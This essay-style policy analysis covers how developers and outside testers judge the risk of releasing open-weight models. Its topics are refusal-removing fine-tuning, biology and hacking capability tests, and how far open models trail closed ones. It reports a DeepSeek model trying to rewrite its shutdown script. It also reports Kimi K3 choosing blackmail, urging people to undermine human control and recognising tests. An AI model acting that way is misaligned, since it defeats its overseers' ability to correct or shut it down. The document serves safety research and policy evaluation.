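A developer learns little about the danger of publishing a model's weights by counting how often the model refuses, because people can cheaply remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models mostly judged the danger this way.

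In a worst-case test, the developer assumes that someone will remove the model's refusals. It makes a version of the model that complies with harmful requests, and may also train that version to be better at a dangerous task. It then measures that version's abilities and compares them with those of other models and with a danger threshold. The comparison with existing open models shows how much the release would add to what anyone can already download. The comparison with a closed model shows what a criminal might get by tricking a commercial service. The threshold, such as the ability to guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, is used to judge whether the model is too dangerous regardless of what else is available.

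These comparisons can conflict. A model may add nothing beyond what existing open models can do and still exceed the threshold, if those models already exceed it. Being weaker than a closed model is reassuring only if the closed model would be fairly harmless without monitoring, because nobody will monitor the open one.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for safety testing and released it on 5 August. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data and has millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They then played that attacker, applying OpenAI's own training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

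OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that. The first altered version refused almost no requests and did as well as the original on general science questions. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes, and trained it to search the web.

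The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The closed one was OpenAI's o3, in a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its threshold for a model that gives beginners meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could get elsewhere. The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself.

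| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Above their 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely gets written down | Below the 80% that experts reach by majority vote | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | Below the 54% of a strong expert | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
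| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | Below the 36.4% of a strong expert | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The model had extensive knowledge but was worse than good biologists at working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

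Wallace and colleagues tested hacking with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 puzzles, mostly of high-school and college level, and tested it on professional ones. The training made little difference, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained model's score 3 percentage points below o3's. The researchers also had the model attempt a whole attack on each of five simulated networks. No model, including o3, completed any of these attacks unaided.

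An attacker can try again after a failure, so they estimated how much repetition would help with the formula

$$\text{chance of success within } k \text{ tries}=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds, and α is less than 1 if the model tends to fail for the same reason each time. To take invented numbers, a model with a 10% chance per try would succeed within 12 tries 72% of the time if the tries were independent (α = 1), but only 31% of the time with α = 0.5. By fitting this curve to the results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws could afford that many. Someone trying to stay hidden in a company's live network probably couldn't.

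The reasons the model failed matter more for later models than its scores do. It usually knew enough about hacking but wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas. Developers want to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers too, so a result like this goes out of date as general ability improves. Eight months later, as Thinking Machines Lab recounts, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance.

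OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say the added risk is small but their measurements are noisy. They warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps.

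Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model, gpt-oss, so the true worst case for the rival open models is probably higher than their scores. That means gpt-oss probably adds less to what open models can already do than the raw comparison suggests, which makes the conclusion more believable. The difference in training doesn't help with the danger threshold, where underestimating gpt-oss itself would matter.

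According to the model card, the baseline also changed during the tests. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model, and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Moonshot and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI added to the comparison and found about as good as the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases did not make gpt-oss any safer, but they made it easier for OpenAI to argue that publishing it added little. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, its case for publishing would have depended much more on the threshold.

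### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published a similar assessment in 2026 for two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own tests covered weapons and hacking, requests for other harmful content, and misuse of a model that can operate tools. To see whether the models refuse for the right reason, it also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company found the two models in line with other open models on all of these tests.

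Four outside organisations then had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable people, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected that it was being tested.

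The company says these testers found no ability that would meaningfully add to the real-world risk that open models already pose. In some areas, they found only that Inkling's safeguards were no weaker than those of other open models. That helps a company that wants to build a chatbot on Inkling, but it has little bearing on the worst case.

Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

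This test covered a narrower worst case than OpenAI's. As the company describes it, the fine-tuning made the models willing to help, while Wallace and colleagues also tried to make theirs more skilled. The company reports conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the comparison was. It compares its models only with other open models, whereas OpenAI could also report that gpt-oss did not meet a fixed definition of danger.

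The company recognises part of this problem, writing that finding no advance over existing models is "important but not sufficient". It therefore asked whether Inkling would be easier to misuse than models with similar scores, for instance because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. Wallace and colleagues had considered only test scores, which they listed as a limitation of their study. The company also expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier, and plans to widen access to them in stages.

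### What the other developers publish

Few developers publish as much. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposed four approaches to evaluation suited to open weights. It also reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

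DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and described it as only slightly behind the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation. Özcan and colleagues noted in their essay that Alibaba had also presented nothing comparable to the gpt-oss tests with its summer 2025 release. Their longer report from July 2025 described Meta and Mistral as little better. Meta had a safety framework but published no assessment of its newest open models against it, and the framework didn't commit the company to publishing one. Mistral had published a method for filtering user input but no tests of what its models could do.

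A company may have run tests without publishing the results, and Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous anyway. But when developers publish nothing, outsiders can't tell those that test thoroughly from those that don't test at all until one of them has released a dangerous model.

DeepSeek has since changed its position considerably. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. DeepSeek will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, because a model with mediocre overall scores may still lead in one dangerous area.

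| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | A comparison with "red lines" that no model may cross, measures to reduce the risk, tests without protective filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

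DeepSeek will approve online use and publication of the weights separately, so it could offer a model on its website and never let anyone download it. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had shown why testing without filters matters. In its tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and in 40% with them off.

If DeepSeek follows this policy, it will do more than most of the developers that Paskov and colleagues reviewed. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Future model cards will list the risks it evaluated and its reasons for release. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the policy doesn't identify any model DeepSeek is holding back, so it is too early to know how strict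 the company will be.

The lowest level, L1, also has a gap. If a rival published a model that crossed DeepSeek's red lines on biology, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 even if it crossed them too, and DeepSeek could publish it under ordinary procedures. The release might do little extra harm, since the rival's model would already be available, but one careless company would have weakened the standard for a more careful one. DeepSeek could close the gap by comparing every model with the red lines, whatever its level.

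### Who checks the developer's answer

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab each chose the tests for a model it wanted to release, and decided what counted as a small risk. OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its method, but they had no say over the release. They read an early draft, saw unpublished details and had an hour to question the people who wrote it. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it strengthened the training on faulty protocols and added a new protocol test whose answers the model couldn't have seen before. It declined to rerun all the tests with better supporting software because it expected little gain.

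Governments don't fill this role for open models either. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the Trump administration's voluntary programme for reviewing AI models before release apparently excludes open weights, though little about the programme is public. If so, the programme leaves out the models that companies can't withdraw after release.

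Outsiders can always test an open model once its weights are public, and they have tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and its successor, K3. British and American government testers also assessed K3's hacking ability. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, examined K3's general behaviour two weeks after Moonshot published the weights. He ran the model once through Moonshot's own service, with the service's filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning on, and once from the published weights on another company's computers, with both off.

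| Behaviour | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choice in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone | 4% | 22–26% |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Score on a test of honesty under pressure (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Harmless requests refused or left unanswered | 70% | 4% |

Someone who tested only Moonshot's service would wrongly conclude that the K3 model people download is honest, well behaved and far too cautious. Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning together, so his figures don't show which change caused the difference. He did the audit alone, and Moonshot had not replied when he published it.

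Agarwal also didn't test the worst case. He asked single questions with the default settings, gave the model no tools and didn't fine-tune it. His best evidence about dangerous knowledge is K3's score of 88.9% on the biology questions of WMDP, compared with 85.0% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can get many of those questions right without knowing any biology.

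Agarwal also ran into two problems that other outside testers are likely to meet. The first was that K3 often recognised that it was in a test. It wrote this in all 100 transcripts that he checked by hand, and in 42 it named the exact test. Its behaviour in tests may therefore differ from its behaviour elsewhere, although it sometimes chose blackmail even when it had recognised the test. The second was that OpenAI revoked his access for prohibited biological use after he sent biology questions to its models, which he was using for comparison and to grade answers. An effective safeguard against bioterrorism can also block people who are testing another company's model.

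### What attackers may add later

A test before release can measure only what the tester manages to get out of the model. Let *S* be the score after the tester's best effort, *G* the improvement that someone else could still add, and *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The model is safe by this measure only if

$$S+G<T$$

The developer knows *S* and has to guess the other two. Wallace and colleagues made a serious attempt to estimate *G* for hacking. None of the several other ways they tried to improve the model's results added more than four percentage points. But they acknowledge that their tools were simple and their training data was limited, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Other researchers had already done better by letting several AI agents divide up an attack. In biology, more training on the texts that OpenAI had filtered out might also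 have helped.

The estimate also applies only to the methods available in August 2025, while people can keep improving the same weights for years. If OpenAI repeated the tests with better tools and got bad results, it could only warn people.

Each modified copy is also a slightly different model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes how hard it would be to evaluate the thousands of versions on sites such as Hugging Face, especially with tests that involve further training, which take a lot of computing power. For most of these versions, the best evidence is still whatever testing the original developer did before release. This makes it more important to leave a wide margin between *S* and *T*, as DeepSeek's rule for its highest level does. A rule that only compares a model with its rivals doesn't use *T* at all.

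### Exam questions and laboratory work

Most of the biology tests consist of written questions, because a computer can grade thousands overnight. Someone trying to make a virus also has to keep cells alive, choose the right chemicals and notice when something has gone wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do this work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a properly equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

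A random half of the participants could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

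Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that at the low rates they observed, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

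Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners could do a task without AI, about 14% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be from 7% to 26%. The interval includes no effect, though they estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps.

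These results differ greatly from those of the written tests. The AI group could use o3, among other models, and o3 beats most experts on OpenAI's questions about unwritten know-how. But beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

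For gpt-oss, this is fairly reassuring. Hong and colleagues' participants had o3 and other strong models with the filters off, and gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, so it would probably have given a beginner modest help at most. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because it used models from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. But the work would have been harder, with or without AI, if participants had also had to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory.

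The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a developer that wants to publish weights next month can't wait for a similar trial and will have to rely on written tests. These are more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that can't find the mistake in a written protocol is unlikely to help a beginner fix a failed experiment, and in August 2025 OpenAI could still take that kind of reassurance from the protocol tests. A model that passes every written test might make a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed or ten times as likely, and the developer would have to decide whether to publish without knowing which.

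## How far open models trail closed ones

Measurements of the capability lag (L in the equation for the window) in 2025 and 2026 ranged from about three to ten months. They vary partly because open models are closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others, and partly because testers measure the lag in different ways.

### Counting the months

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June 2026 with a general index of capability. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

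So the 3.4-month lag applies to a level that closed developers had already passed. It doesn't show how long open developers will take to reach 60, and nobody can measure that lag until an open model gets there.

Measuring the lag only when an open model is released also understates it a little, because the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore measures the lag on every day in a period and takes the average. On its general index, it found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months from January to late May 2026. The second period is so short that this is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

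The four-month figure also rests on a lenient test of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the 5% rule it can count as having matched closed models that scored a few points higher. This means that noisier scores shorten the estimated lag.

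The choice of test matters at least as much. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. It also says that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

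The lag also varies by subject. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and did slightly better than GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems. On a set of hacking puzzles it scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, in which open models trailed by about seven months.

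A tester's budget can matter more than any of this. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by the length of hacking task, in an expert's working time, that they complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, it managed 10.5 hours. They found that task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth

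$$5.7\times\log_2\frac{10.5}{3.1}\approx 10\text{ months}$$

of progress. The same study put Z.ai's GLM-5 only 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Someone who gave the open model a larger budget than the closed one could find no lag at all.

How capable a model appears also depends on how much effort testers put in. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. They spent over $100,000 on experiments and a realistic test environment, after which a successful attack on each new version of Firefox cost about $1,000. A tester who gave up sooner might have concluded that the model couldn't do it. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, but they caution that better prompts might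 still have worked.

### The British hacking tests

The most careful study of how far open models lag in a dangerous field is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested the two open models it thought most likely to be best at hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

It first gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could do 18 of the tasks, while eight required ten or more years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

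AISI then had the models attack simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route from the first foothold to stealing data, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
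| Result on "The Last Ones" | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full-length network attack | $46 (Opus: $85) | $1.19 (Opus: $85) |
| Average cost of a task that both it and its closed match always solve | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI concluded that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. It had found a gap of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models released from January to September 2025. The seven-month figure applies only to GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the closed frontier when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, since it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because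 it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a criminal is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. One attempt with Opus cost $85, which would buy 71 attempts with V4-Pro. Where success is partly luck, the extra attempts make the lag shorter at equal cost than at equal tokens, but they won't help if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so someone who rents hardware may pay more or less.

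AISI warns that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and it warns against applying the result to anything but hacking. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI would not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

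### Kimi K3, then GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while only Moonshot held the weights, the British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests, "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench. ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. It scores how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards making the target run whatever code the attacker wants (arbitrary code execution). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

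| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table suggests.

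K3's lag behind closed models differs widely between these tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first closed model to complete "The Last Ones", and K3 completed it a little over three months later. K3 was much further behind on ExploitBench, where it had produced no complete exploits while the leading American models managed about half.

Even on the network attack, the three-month lag is only for succeeding once. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts, and K3 had not matched that. Whether this matters depends on the attacker. If K3's attempts are independent, ten of them have a 65% chance of at least one success, which is good enough for a criminal with many poorly defended targets. A spy who needs to get into one particular network without setting off alarms can't risk nine failures. "The Last Ones" has no alarms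 or defenders, so it doesn't test whether a model can avoid detection.

The larger gap didn't last long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). By that measure, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that models like Mythos Preview are now in general circulation. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Lambert, who thinks people have exaggerated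 the danger of open models, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold.

A model that matches Mythos Preview may still trail the frontier. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, while the leading American models in the government tests succeeded on about half the flaws. Either the best American models had become much more capable than Mythos Preview by July, or the institutes' set-up helped them perform much better.

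Other autumn tests put GLM-5.3 further back. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months. In a separate test, which involved finding flaws planted in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on such tests can therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on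 unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the effect on the estimated lag is unclear.

In November, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated networks built by the testing company Vals. OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, available only to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Converting the eight-point gap into months would require knowing when a closed model first reached 73%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

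### A steady lag with rising ability

Özcan and colleagues described open models as continuing to close the gap with closed ones, but the evidence is mixed. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly. For late 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general lag of 4–8 months, using other people's data, and described it as the result of two years of narrowing. Epoch's average for much the same period was 3 months. Because two careful organisations differ this much about the same models, a change of a month or two isn't good evidence of a trend.

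That open models are becoming more capable is not in doubt, and for safety this matters more. Suppose the length of hacking task that closed models can manage doubles every *d* months, and open models follow L months behind. Closed models can then manage tasks

$$2^{L/d}$$

times as long as open models can. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of 5.7, that is about 2.1 times. If open developers halved the lag to three months, they would gain a factor of 1.4, once. If they never gained a day on the closed frontier, their models would still manage tasks 4.3 times as long after a year. Most of the added danger in a year comes from general progress and little of it from catching up.

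Faster progress can also make open models look as if they are falling behind while they become dangerous sooner. If the doubling time dropped to three months and the lag stayed at six, closed models would manage tasks four times as long as open ones could, instead of 2.1 times. A report on K3 would then correctly describe a wide and growing gap, even though open models would pass any fixed level of danger earlier.

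In December 2026, AISI called the progress in hacking since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

### When an open model might match GPT-6 Astra

The test behind that remark defines a dangerous capability precisely enough to support an estimate. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route in. The attacker must gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

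The test was far harder than "The Last Ones", but easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Because closed models can already do this, C in the equation is zero and only the lag remains. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so three months of the lag had passed by early December.

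| Assumed lag | Reason for choosing it | An open model gets there | Time left in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Low end of AISI's figures | January 2027 | 1 month |
| 7 months | High end of Epoch's hacking index | April 2027 | 4 months |
| 10 months | High end of AISI's figures for 2025 | July 2027 | 7 months |

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar forecast alongside AISI's results. It cited AISI's latest estimate of a four-to-six-month lag and expected open models to match Astra's hacking abilities sometime in 2027. The middle row seems to me the best single guess, because a capability that needs days of sustained work is more like AISI's network attacks than its short tasks, and open models did worse on the attacks. The early date is still quite possible. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Ament and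 colleagues note that the model's early results suggest it may be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

An organisation that takes half a year to replace old equipment would certainly not finish in time under the first row, and might just finish under the last. The uncertainty about L is therefore large compared with the time available. It would matter less for a capability that closed models won't have for another three years, because errors in forecasting C would be much larger than a few months.

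No comparable estimate exists for biology, and AISI's warning means the one for hacking can't be applied to it. The tests of gpt-oss hint at the lag, since the fine-tuned model at best roughly matched o3, which was less than four months older. AISI says in the *Trends Report* that it first saw models write workable protocols for dual-use experiments, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, in late 2024. If the lag in biology is between four and ten months, open models gained this ability during 2025. That would mean the time to work out safe release has already run out for this one ability, although the trial with beginners in Massachusetts suggests that people with good written advice still mostly fail in the lab.

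### What could lengthen the lag

American export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China, where most of the strongest open models come from. More computing power helps, but open developers have needed surprisingly little of it to catch up. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing as training Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if it is several times too high, the chip shortage delayed open developers less than the difference in computing would suggest.

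GLM-5.3 is an even harder case for chip controls. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows the initial run on vast amounts of text. If so, an open developer went from no complete exploits to Mythos Preview's level in about two months without another huge training run. Post-training needs chips too, and a base model can presumably be improved only so far this way, so controls may have more effect on the next generation. But they also have to keep restricted chips from the developers they target, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips.

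Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so K3 would have had few examples to learn from. If the explanation is right, filters on closed models protect the public both by blocking criminals' requests and by keeping hacking skill out of models distilled from them. But the allegation is unproven, and GLM-5.3 is a reason to expect less from the second effect. A developer that wants hacking ability can train for it directly, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works.

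The lag would grow most if the leading open developers stopped publishing their best models. Meta did this in April 2026, when it offered Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. The best open model that month scored under 152. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have dropped to about two months. Alibaba has also kept some of its Qwen models closed.

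One developer's restraint does little to lengthen the lag, because the lag depends on whichever open model is best. If Moonshot had never released K3, GLM-5.3 would have arrived on the same day. Z.ai's delay added two weeks. DeepSeek's new conditions for publishing its most capable models could add months to the lag if Z.ai and Moonshot adopted something similar.

Closed developers can lengthen the lag too, by keeping a dangerous model away from people who would copy it. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release and gave it to selected defenders. Rivals therefore had little chance to train on its outputs, but GLM-5.3 still matched it on ExploitBench within five months. Withholding a model also makes the lag harder to measure, because Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results.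 If a company uses a model internally for half a year before announcing it, the true lag is half a year longer than the measured one.

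## What has been observed after release

Capability tests show what open models can do, but to learn how people actually use them, researchers rely on public evidence: the modified copies users upload, the applications they build, and the occasional attack that somebody investigates. People often cite the number of copies as if it measured harm, because copies are easier to count.

### Thousands of uncensored copies

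For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608, with at least 43.1 million downloads. They made up about 0.4% of the models on the site, and together they had only slightly more downloads than one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

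Some of the search words, such as "roleplay", don't necessarily mean that anyone removed a model's refusals, so Sokhansanj tried 50 unsafe requests on 20 of the modified models. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Many of these copies therefore probably do refuse less, as their names imply.

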